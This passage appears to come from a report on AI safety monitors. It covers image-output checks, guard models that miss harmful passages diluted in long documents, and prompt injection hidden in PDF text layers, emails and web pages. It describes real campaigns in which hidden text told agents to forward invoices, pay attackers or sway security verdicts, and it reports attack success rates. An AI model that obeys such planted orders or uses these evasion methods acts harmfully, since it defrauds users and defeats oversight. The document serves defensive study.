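The number of pictures that both checks caught, presumably the most blatant ones, fell the most. If web searches had introduced a lot of new harm, the prompt check should have missed more pictures, but the number it missed also fell, from 156 to 108. Searches may still have introduced some harm that was hidden by a larger fall in other pictures. Running thinking mode with its tools switched off would help settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such run.

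The "neither check" row matters most to users because they would have seen those pictures. Safe completions cut the number of violating pictures by 70% but seem to have done little to reduce the number that neither check caught. With so few pictures, the true change in that number could be anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 50%, and repeated runs of one prompt may account for several of the 58 misses. Still, the model's training and the two checks seem to have succeeded largely on the same requests. The training would matter far more to a developer who had no image check.

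### How 99% and 87.5% can both be true

OpenAI also reports that 99.2% of thinking-mode outputs were safe. This is consistent with a recall of 87.5% because recall is measured over only the 464 violating pictures, while the safe-output figure covers all 6,944. Of those, 6,480 were harmless before any check ran, and the checks caught 406 of the rest.

$$\text{unsafe share} = \text{violating share} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

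In thinking mode that is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%. In instant mode it is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%. The two rates are nearly identical because the instant model generates far more violating pictures but the monitor catches a larger share of them.

The unsafe share is the more useful number for a parent who wants to know how often a determined teenager would succeed. An engineer can learn little about the monitor from it, because the model's own behaviour affects it so much. Without a monitor, thinking mode would still have scored 93.3% and instant mode 78.0%.

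The safe-output score also doesn't measure needless blocking, because it counts a harmless picture as safe whether or not the user receives it. The instant model drew 2,427 harmless pictures in the test, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of them the checks would have blocked. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains of refusals from the same image model. The output check had blocked a picture of two women in goth make-up hosting an aerobics show as "sexual", although the user writes that ChatGPT always succeeds. This is one person's account of a kind of error for which the system card gives no figure.

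### Hostile prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent what users normally ask for. The 22% of pictures that violated policy in instant mode reflects how well the testers chose their prompts, and the share in daily use is surely far smaller. But even a low rate can produce many unsafe pictures when volume is high. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as those in the test (an invented share), about 3,500 unsafe pictures would get through each week at instant mode's rate. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would block about 4 million harmless ones a week.

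Recall may also be higher or lower in ordinary traffic, and it is hard to guess which. Most people who want a forbidden picture will ask for it plainly, which should make their requests easier to catch. But some may ask for kinds of harm that the testers didn't think of, and those requests may be harder to catch.

When OpenAI ran a second hostile test of Images 2.0 in September, as a baseline for version 2.5, unsafe pictures got through on 1.64% of prompts, almost twice the April rate. The company doesn't explain the difference, and the set of prompts may have changed. The rates for the two versions of Images 2.5 were 1.09% and 1.41%, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

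In the September tests on sexual content, Images 2.0 drew few safe pictures, but the monitor blocked about 98% of the unsafe ones. On violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the monitor blocked only about 80% of the unsafe pictures, the lowest rate for any subject. That figure is uncertain because the percentages imply that only about 30 pictures in this group were unsafe, of which six got through.

A test on a fixed set of prompts can't predict how many harmful images a feature will produce, because the total depends on how many people use it, which only live traffic can show. In January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated, extrapolating from a sample, that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which had just gained one-click image editing, made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

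OpenAI has since begun to report on live use for a different system, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier's model card, published in November (OpenAI, 2026), has separate parts for offline and online evaluation and explains online precision. The Images 2.0 card has no equivalent.

### Infographics that could help a novice

The danger of a picture about biological or chemical weapons depends mostly on whether its information is correct. OpenAI gave Images 2.0 prompts that might lead it to draw, for example, an infographic to help a beginner make a biotoxin. A bioweapons expert reviewed the pictures and judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice.

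Thinking mode may make this problem worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports that its image model received a rating of 1,114 on a test of factual infographics when it used reasoning and search, compared with 1,074 without them. The test wasn't about weapons, but checking facts before drawing could also make a dangerous diagram more accurate.

OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the reasoning model enforces this policy on everything that enters or leaves the generator. If a user uploads a dangerous diagram and asks for a clearer copy, the model should therefore check both the upload and the result. OpenAI also uses the image monitor's findings in its account reviews.

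To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text monitor for biology but gives neither number. If all 772 images were violations, as the description suggests, OpenAI could use them to measure recall but not precision. It doesn't describe a comparison set of harmless pictures, such as textbook drawings of bacteria.

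In September, OpenAI tried a more direct measure of what an image model can do. It asked Images 2.5 to answer biology and cybersecurity questions from its language model tests by drawing a picture containing its reasoning and final answer. Graders marked only the final answer. Both versions of the model fell below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both subjects, though the company kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The cybersecurity test was a change from April, when OpenAI had argued that an image model posed no meaningful cybersecurity risk because it couldn't write and run code.

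### What other developers disclose

Google DeepMind's February card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which generates and edits pictures, gives detailed quality ratings for seven image systems or configurations but no rates of harmful output or recall for any filter. It lists prohibited subjects and safety methods, including testing by specialist teams and safety filtering, and refers readers to the card for the underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, for more on safety. For severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, and reasoned that the image model would perform similarly. The two models may have learned similar things, but this provides no evidence about whether a filter can recognise a dangerous diagram.

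Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that generates and edits video, does address a risk that OpenAI's hostile prompts don't cover. It separates deliberate misuse from failures during harmless use. An innocent request that produces a degrading picture is a failure of the second kind, and a prompt check can't be expected to stop it.

*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, gives a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. Nano Banana Pro often changed a request to make a safer picture, much as OpenAI's thinking model does. Seedream tended to either block a request or draw something highly toxic. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 99% because the prompts and graders were different.

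OpenAI now discloses less about the two checks. The September card reports how many pictures the whole system blocked but doesn't give separate recall figures for the prompt check and the image check, so readers can't tell whether the prompt check has improved since April.

With live video, developers may have to give up checking the finished output before the user sees any of it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, explains that the video company Runway normally scans both the user's inputs and the finished video. When a model streams video as it generates it, the viewer sees each frame before Runway can check the whole video. Runway therefore scans frames during the stream, in under half a second, and stops the stream if it finds a problem. It then checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, in case the frames are harmful only in sequence.

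## Long documents: why guard models lose a harmful passage

A guard model can receive every word of a document and still miss the one harmful paragraph in it. Developers train and test most guard models on short messages, but people now give assistants contracts, reports and whole code repositories. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) takes labelled passages from 17 public safety tests and measures how well guard models recognise them inside much longer texts. In each test, the average prompt is at most 200 words long and the average reply at most 300.

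### A harmful passage among Wikipedia articles

The test uses about 15,200 passages, some safe and some unsafe. The team surrounded each one with text from English Wikipedia to reach one of eight total lengths, which double from 256 words to 32,768 (about 65 pages). The passage sits at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. To keep the filler harmless, the team discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guard models flagged. Each passage appears once with random filler and once with filler on a similar topic, which makes 30,400 documents.

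Each document keeps the label of its passage, so a guard should still output "unsafe" when a harmful request is between two articles about rivers. The team ran 13 guard models, two of which have both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 configurations.

Average recall fell by 50 points, from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. Meanwhile the share of safe documents that the guards correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows recall for five of the configurations, with the share of safe documents passed in the last column:

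| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe documents passed at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.36% | 76.32% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 56.94% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.50% | 25.05% | 9.09% | 7.27% | 98.62% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.86% | 84.55% | 79.95% | 33.45% | 95.25% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.86% | 89.23% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 77.81% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.73% | 81.59% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 79.94% |

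WildGuard's 0.09% is about two documents out of 2,200. Some of its failures would be easy to notice, because at that length about 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict. The researchers counted these as wrong answers, but an operator could treat them as alarms. Llama Guard 4 almost always gave a readable verdict, which was nearly always "safe". It had already lost more than half its recall at 1,024 words, or about two pages, so the problem isn't confined to very long files.

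GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open-weight guard model from OpenAI, had the smallest drop in recall, at 15 points. It also flagged about a fifth of the safe documents at every length.

### Dilution matters more than length

Adding filler to a document makes it longer and shrinks the harmful passage's share of it. A 100-word passage is 39% of a 256-word document but 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. This shrinking share, called *dilution*, could make a guard model miss the passage even if length alone did not affect its accuracy.

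To separate the two effects, the team made a second set of documents with no filler at all. They repeated each harmful passage until it filled the required length, so the document grew but remained harmful throughout. The table averages the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting:

| Document | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in harmless filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.9 points |
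| Passage repeated | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.9 points |

If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. However, this comparison probably understates the effect of length. The longest document made by repeating a 100-word passage contains about 328 copies, so a guard that missed half the text would still have read the passage many times. With filler, the passage appears only once, and the guard may miss the part that contains it.

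Guards also caught more harmful passages at the start or end of a document than in the middle. For prompts, the difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. For replies, guards caught passages most often at the start, at every length.

The topic of the filler had a smaller effect. Recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a similar topic to the passage. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the risky subject active in the model, whereas the model is more likely to miss a harmful request in an unrelated article.

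Harmful requests don't usually appear inside Wikipedia text, so the team repeated the test on six guards with 800 passages and three other kinds of filler text. Between the shortest and longest documents, recall fell by 41 points when the filler was real chat logs, 35 when it was computer code and 33 when it was Chinese Wikipedia.

### From attention to the verdict

A guard model reads the whole input and then, at the last position, computes one score for "unsafe" and another for "safe". It draws on the earlier words through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes. Each of the model's many attention heads has its own weights, which sum to 1, so any weight on filler leaves less for the harmful passage.

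A simplified head shows the effect. Suppose it gives each word of the passage *r* times as much weight as each word of filler. With *m* words of passage and *n* words of filler, the passage receives this share of the head's attention:

$$a = \frac{m r}{m r + n}$$

If an attention head gives each word in a 100-word passage 20 times the weight of each word outside it (an invented ratio), the passage receives 93% of the head's attention in a 256-word document. At the same ratio, it receives only 6% in a 32,768-word document.

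Chen, Wu and Hu measured the attention weights in six guard models. Averaged over all heads, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest documents. They also measured the margin, the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score. The guard flags a document when the margin is positive. Margins shrank in longer documents in all six models, and in several models many fell below zero. Neither change occurred when the harmful passage filled the document.

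Attention, margin and recall also rose and fell together across the six models and eight lengths, even after the researchers adjusted for length. That is only 48 data points, from six models. The researchers say the correlations don't prove cause, so they ran two experiments that changed what the guard could attend to.

In the first experiment, the researchers used documents of 8,192 words or more. The six guards caught 47.8% of the harmful documents when they could see the full text. Recall rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the guard's instructions, but fell to 24.0% when they showed an equal amount of random filler instead. A shorter input therefore helps only if it still contains the harmful passage. Since the guards flagged 24.0% of the documents from filler that contained nothing harmful, some of their correct verdicts on the full documents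 may also have been false alarms.

The second experiment changed only 5% of the heads, the ones that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler. Multiplying their attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of random heads had almost no effect. This supports the proposed mechanism, but hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

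### Two remedies that need no retraining

The simpler remedy is *chunked detection*. The operator cuts the document into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each and flags the document if any chunk is unsafe. A 100-word passage that is 0.3% of the full document is 78% of a 128-word chunk, if the whole passage falls inside that chunk.

Splitting a document into chunks often splits the harmful passage too. If the passage starts at a random point, a boundary cuts it about 77% of the time with 128-word chunks and 19% of the time with 512-word chunks. The team's chunks didn't overlap. Overlapping them by at least the length of the passage would keep it whole in at least one chunk, but there would be more chunks to check.

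*Attention-head sharpening* leaves the document in one piece and exaggerates the preferences of the heads that favour harmful passages. Nobody has to tell the model where the passage is. In the simplified head, sharpening replaces *r* with a power of itself:

$$r \rightarrow r^{1/\tau}, \quad 0 < \tau < 1$$

With τ at 0.5, a preference of 20 to 1 becomes 400 to 1, and the passage's share of attention in the longest document rises from 6% to 55%. Real attention heads also favour some harmless words, and sharpening exaggerates that preference too. Chunking works with any guard, but sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can't apply it to a guard that runs behind somebody else's interface.

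The researchers chose the chunk size or the amount of sharpening separately for each guard, according to the document's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. They tuned these choices on 70% of the Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages for six guards on the remaining passages and on four other tests:

| Test | Measure | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
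| Long attack prompts (MSJ) | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Long attack prompts (NINJA) | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long replies (Qwen3GuardTest) | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long replies (ReasoningShieldTest) | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunking raised scores by 21.8 points on average, and sharpening raised them by 12.6. The guards that long documents had hurt most generally improved the most. Chunking added 40 points for NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V3 and nothing for PolyGuard. Using one fixed chunk size for each guard gave most of the benefit without the elaborate tuning, with an average of 82.2 across the five tests, compared with 83.6 for the tuned version.

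Both methods require a moderate amount of extra compute. In each, the guard first reads the whole document and keeps any "unsafe" verdict, so only documents that it calls safe need a second pass. Chunking processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for the shortest documents and 2.9 times as many for the longest. The second pass probably uses more tokens than the first because every chunk needs its own copy of the guard's instructions. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading.

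### The price of many checks

A guard that checks 64 chunks has 64 chances to raise a false alarm. If *f* is the false-positive rate on one harmless chunk, the guard passes that chunk with probability 1 − *f*. If errors are independent, it passes all *n* chunks with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless file is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks (*f* = 1%), it would wrongly flag 47% of harmless files that have 64 chunks (*n* = 64). To keep the rate for these files at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 6,400. Raising the threshold for a flag could achieve that, but it would lower recall.

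Errors aren't usually independent. In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to a chat service whose filter wrongly flagged about 1% of messages. The formula predicts a false alarm in 4.9% of five-message conversations, and in nearly 10% if the filter also checks the service's replies. In production, the rate per conversation was only about 1.8 times the rate per message. The researchers attribute this to real conversations being heavily skewed towards safe use. Similarly, a long file about gardening may contain no chunk that nearly triggers the guard, while a file about explosives regulation may contain dozens.

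Chunking still greatly increased false alarms in the *LongGuard* test. With 512-word chunks, the six guards wrongly flagged 14% of safe documents that fitted in a single chunk and 35% of those with 64 chunks. With 64-word chunks, the longest documents had 512 chunks, and the guards flagged 75% of the safe ones. The rates may be higher for real files, because the team had already removed any piece of Wikipedia that a guard flagged.

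By the same formula, a false-positive rate of only about 0.4% on each of the 63 extra chunks would produce the rise from 14% to 35%. A guard can therefore look very accurate on single pages and still wrongly flag many long reports.

False alarms also inflate recall, because a harmful document counts as caught even if the guard flagged only a harmless chunk. When a guard flags three quarters of safe documents, it would also flag most harmful ones, even if it detected none of the harmful passages.

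Much of this does not show up in F1 scores. About 58% of the documents in the Wikipedia test are unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every document would have an F1 of about 73, well above the 64.9 that the guards scored without a remedy. At the longest length, 64-word and 512-word chunks have nearly the same F1 (76.1 and 77.5), although the smaller chunks cause more than twice as many false alarms.

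The tuned version of chunking avoided the worst settings, but false positives on the Wikipedia test still rose from 17% to 29%, which means about 12,000 more false alarms for every 100,000 harmless documents. The published averages imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%. Sharpening raised false positives on the Wikipedia test less, to 22%, and lowered them on both sets of long replies. Sharpening looks like the better first choice for an operator who runs an open-weight guard and has few harmful documents among many harmless ones.

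### Harm that no chunk contains

Splitting a document into chunks and flagging it if any chunk is unsafe works only when at least one chunk is harmful on its own. A harmful document may state its purpose in one place and give the details in another, so that each chunk looks ordinary and the document passes. Separate checks of image and text miss the rooftop pair for the same reason.

Researchers studying document search and question answering have found the same problem. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 817 questions about documents of 100 pages or more, supplied as page images. Splitting the documents and merging the partial answers worked no better than submitting all the pages at once, because the merging step couldn't recover evidence missing from all the partial answers.

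Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, found a case where scoring a long input in smaller pieces made a guard less accurate. kNNGuard compares a new input with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples and scores it by the ones it most resembles. One of its tasks is to check whether an answer at the end of the input agrees with the source passage before it. When Ronchetti scored a language model's internal state every 256 tokens, all but the last reading came before the answer and so couldn't help check it. The guard's ranking accuracy on long inputs fell from 0.607 to 0.562, where 0.5 is guessing.

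Larger chunks keep more of the context but bring back dilution. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes a compromise for search, in which the system looks for matches among pieces of about 320 tokens, then retrieves the larger section around each match, up to 3,500 tokens. A monitor could similarly check small chunks first, then run a slower check on the section around each flagged chunk, but it would miss harm that no small chunk hints at.

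### Documents that don't fit

Every guard model has a context window, the most text it can take in at once. If a document is longer, the guard never receives the rest. Llama Guard 2 has a window of about 8,000 tokens, so *AprielGuard* left it out of a comparison with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for manipulative prompts, takes only 512 tokens, so *AprielGuard* ran it on overlapping chunks and used the highest score.

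Commercial services also limit how much text they accept. Model Armor, which screens prompts and replies for companies that build on Google's cloud, accepted up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. By August 2026, the limit for its main filters was 65,536 tokens, still only about 6% of the longest prompt that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts.

If a text exceeds the token limit and the filter finds no match, Model Armor returns the message "Detection skipped as token limit exceeded", according to Google Cloud's documentation. It also skips files larger than 4 MB. Software that looks only for a positive match would let a skipped document through as if it had passed. A safer design splits the text or holds it back when a check is skipped. Model Armor also has a real-time streaming mode with no token limit.

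Microsoft's filter, by contrast, accepts 10,000 characters at a time and returns an error for anything longer, according to its *Prompt Shields* documentation. A developer is less likely to overlook an error. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI services, splits long prompts at that limit, and according to its *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* page, Microsoft charges for every chunk. A document of 32,768 words would need about 20 chunks.

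### Guards that hold up better

Training on long inputs may prevent much of the loss. ServiceNow trained its guard on long inputs and tested it on 282 long items, including incident reports, conversations and retrieved documents. The team inserted harmful or manipulative content at various depths in harmless texts. *AprielGuard* reports 96% recall for harmful content and a 1% false-positive rate.

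That is far better than any result in the *LongGuard* test, but the results aren't comparable. The ServiceNow team wrote its own test and ran no other guard on it. Its guard's recall is also only 89% on public tests with mostly short inputs. Length is unlikely to make harmful content easier to find, so the inserted passages were probably more blatant than those in the public tests. When the guard wrote out its reasoning first, recall fell to 78% on the long items but fell only two points on the public tests. A guard that writes out its reasoning may therefore need separate testing on long documents.

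A large general-purpose model can also serve as the guard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instructed three Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts combined a request with whole code repositories and could approach a million tokens.

| Model used as guard | Missed in short prompts | Missed in long prompts |
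|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |

Pro and Flash did no worse on long prompts than on short ones. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, did nearly as well as Flash on short prompts but missed more than half of the long attacks. An operator who tested them only on short prompts would see little reason to pay more for Flash. All three models wrongly flagged less than 1% of long harmless prompts. But the test may have been easier than *LongGuard*, because the requests came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, and guards find passages more easily near either end.

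The same researchers found an extreme case of dilution in activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states instead of the text. A probe that averaged its score over every token missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Training another type of probe on long inputs cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

All of these tests insert a harmful passage into harmless text. Ronchetti instead tested kNNGuard on long prompts from an existing safety dataset, where the detector's short reference examples were a larger problem than dilution. The part of kNNGuard that reads a model's internal states had a ranking accuracy of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on those over 1,000. Replacing the short reference examples with long ones raised accuracy on the over-1,000-token prompts to 0.722. Scoring the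 prompt every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised it further to 0.828.

Another part of kNNGuard reads only the first 256 tokens, yet it scored 0.785 on the same long prompts. Ronchetti scored the beginning, middle and end separately and found that the harmful subject ran through the whole prompt, so almost any stretch was enough to detect it. A guard that reads one page can do well on documents like these, but someone trying to get a harmful passage past a monitor has no reason to spread the subject through the whole document.

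## Files, emails and web pages with text the human reader cannot see

A guard model can miss a harmful passage because the document is long or because the guard's copy doesn't contain the passage. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows how easily two copies of a document can differ. Howard gave two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked each for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge, but both assistants also solved a sixth problem, a quadratic equation that was not on the page.

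Howard had put the equation in the PDF's text layer, the machine-readable text used to search a document, copy from it or read it aloud. When he sent each assistant an unaltered version in a new session with the same request, neither added a sixth problem. The altered text layer also contained instructions for AI systems, such as telling them to identify themselves, which neither assistant visibly obeyed. Claude noted that the extra problem wasn't on the printed page and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as "document content, not instructions", but it still solved the extra problem.

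Each assistant read each version only once, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. But a teacher who looked over the quiz before uploading it would have found nothing wrong. The equation was harmless, but somebody else could use the same space for a worse task.

### Four versions of one document

A document that a user gives an AI system can exist in four versions. A person sees the rendered page. A parser, the program that pulls text out of a file, produces a second version. The model may receive the parser's text, pictures of the pages or both. The monitor may receive the same input as the model, a shortened or cleaned copy, or only the user's typed request.

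A difference between any two of these versions can cause a miss:

| Versions that differ | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person and parser | A quiz has a sixth problem in its text layer | The teacher checks the page and approves the file |
| Person and model | An assistant summarises an email with a hidden order in it | The user can't tell that part of the summary came from the hidden text |
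| Person and monitor | Invisible characters split a word in a phishing email | The filter doesn't recognise a word that the recipient reads normally |
| Parser and model | The parser extracts text, but the model reads pictures of the pages | A check of the extracted text misses writing inside a picture |
| Parser and monitor | The monitor skips files above a size limit | The extracted text reaches the model unchecked |
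| Model and monitor | The monitor reads the user's request but not the attachment | The monitor passes "please deal with this", whatever the attachment contains |

A stranger who plants an order for an agent has the best chance when the model receives it and neither the user nor the monitor does. If *M*, *P* and *G* are the text that reaches the model, the person and the guard, the exposed text is everything in *M* that is in neither of the others:

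$$M \setminus (P \cup G)$$

The sixth problem in Howard's quiz was in *M* but not in *P*. A guard that looked only at pictures of the pages would also have missed it, but one that read the text layer might have flagged it.

Ordinary phishing targets a person, so the text must stay readable to that person while evading the filter. Microsoft (2026) found a large campaign that used invisible characters for this purpose, a trick known from attacks on AI. From 9 February, scammers offering business loans put these characters inside words such as "funding". Recipients read the words normally, but a filter searching for them might find no match. Microsoft had built its search for such characters to find instructions aimed at AI assistants. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, but Microsoft found no instructions for an AI in the messages it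 sampled.

### What attackers hid in 2026

Other criminals have addressed hidden text to AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails typically went to financial controllers. The senders posed as co-founders or chief executives of the recipient's company and attached an invoice for about $88,000, with a discount that would soon expire. Text that the mail program didn't display contained an instruction for AI agents to forward the email and its attachment, unchanged, to an address that appeared to belong to accounts payable. An agent that obeyed would have moved the invoice closer to payment even if the controller ignored the email.

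Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent does not say how many emails there were or describe a case of a real agent forwarding one.

Barracuda, another security company, published a similar finding on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email that gave its human reader a password-protected attachment, which many scanners can't inspect, along with the password. Hidden text in the email could make an AI assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent, so a person who had overlooked the email might open it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a fake priority item about changing a supplier's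 payment details.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two web campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling agents to rank it first. The attackers had pushed both sites up in search results so that agents would find them.

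Zscaler also tested its own agent in an isolated environment, and the agent made the fraudulent payment with 4 of the 26 models tried. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

None of these accounts identifies a real user's agent that followed hidden instructions, but this is only weak evidence that no agent has. When hidden text makes an agent forward an invoice, the record looks like ordinary work, and the user is unlikely to complain because they never saw the instruction.

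### Why a content classifier passes the order

A guard model that looks for violent or criminal content would probably pass the order to forward the invoice, because only its source makes it an attack. A classifier that receives only the text gives the same verdict whether the user or a stranger wrote it. To tell the two cases apart, it also needs the source as an input.

Even knowing the source of an instruction doesn't settle every case. A supplier may legitimately write "please forward this to accounts" to a human reader, and an agent whose user has told it to deal with the inbox may be right to forward the message. Howard treats this as a question of who defines the assignment. He had asked for a complete answer sheet, and an assistant that found six problems could reasonably have thought that "complete" meant six. A monitor would need to know how much authority the user meant to give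 the agent, and the user may never have decided that.

In the 2026 campaigns, the concealment itself was the best clue. An honest sender has little reason to hide a request from the person meant to carry it out, so a monitor can treat even a harmless instruction as suspicious if only the machine can read it. Sublime's detection combined hidden instructions with other signs, including a first-time sender and a fabricated reply chain. But Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports an attack that needed no concealment, in which the person, the parser and the model could all have received the same text. To catch that attack, a monitor has to detect that the email thread is fake.

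### How often models follow planted orders

A monitor's failure to catch a planted instruction matters less if the model ignores the instruction. Developers measure how often a model follows such instructions by placing them in web pages, emails and files. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent, an early browser agent, resisted 99.5% of attacks in its text browser and 95% in its visual browser. On two tests of data theft, it resisted only 78% and 67% of attacks.

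The table gives results from 2026 as attack success rates, so lower is better. VentureBeat and The Decoder took the figures for Claude from Anthropic's system cards. The August and October figures for OpenAI's models appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
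|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
| | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
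| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

Attack success depends heavily on the channel. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards, but almost a fifth of single attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. OpenAI's models resist direct attacks by users far better than indirect attacks, which third parties plant in content the model reads. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, and indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often.

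Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, but by less than they would if attempts were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have resisted repeated attempts. For any model, an estimate that assumes independence can therefore overstate what a persistent attacker gains.

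Safeguards outside the model cut successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 98%, but they cut the attack success rate at 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 by only about a quarter. The models and interfaces differed, so these results don't show whether the safeguards had improved or whether repeated attempts had made them less effective. VentureBeat reports that with Opus 4.8's thinking mode off, the safeguards reduced successful browser attacks to zero in all 129 environments.

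Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but a test of that size can't exclude a true success rate of up to about 2%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* similarly calls an earlier 1% rate for Anthropic's browser agent a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. New releases also don't always improve on earlier ones. If OpenAI used the same test in September and October, planted instructions succeeded almost 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, and a customer who had read only Astra's score would greatly underestimate Sol's vulnerability.

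Comparisons between developers are even less reliable because their tests differ. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. An outside benchmark such as Gray Swan's partly avoids this problem by giving every model the same test. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, close to the 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections.

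### Text that sways the monitor's verdict

Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the planted text Sublime Security finds in real emails is meant to make AI security tools return a harmless verdict, rather than to influence assistants. Sublime's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls attacks on security tools "indirect" and attacks on agents "direct", while OpenAI would call both indirect.

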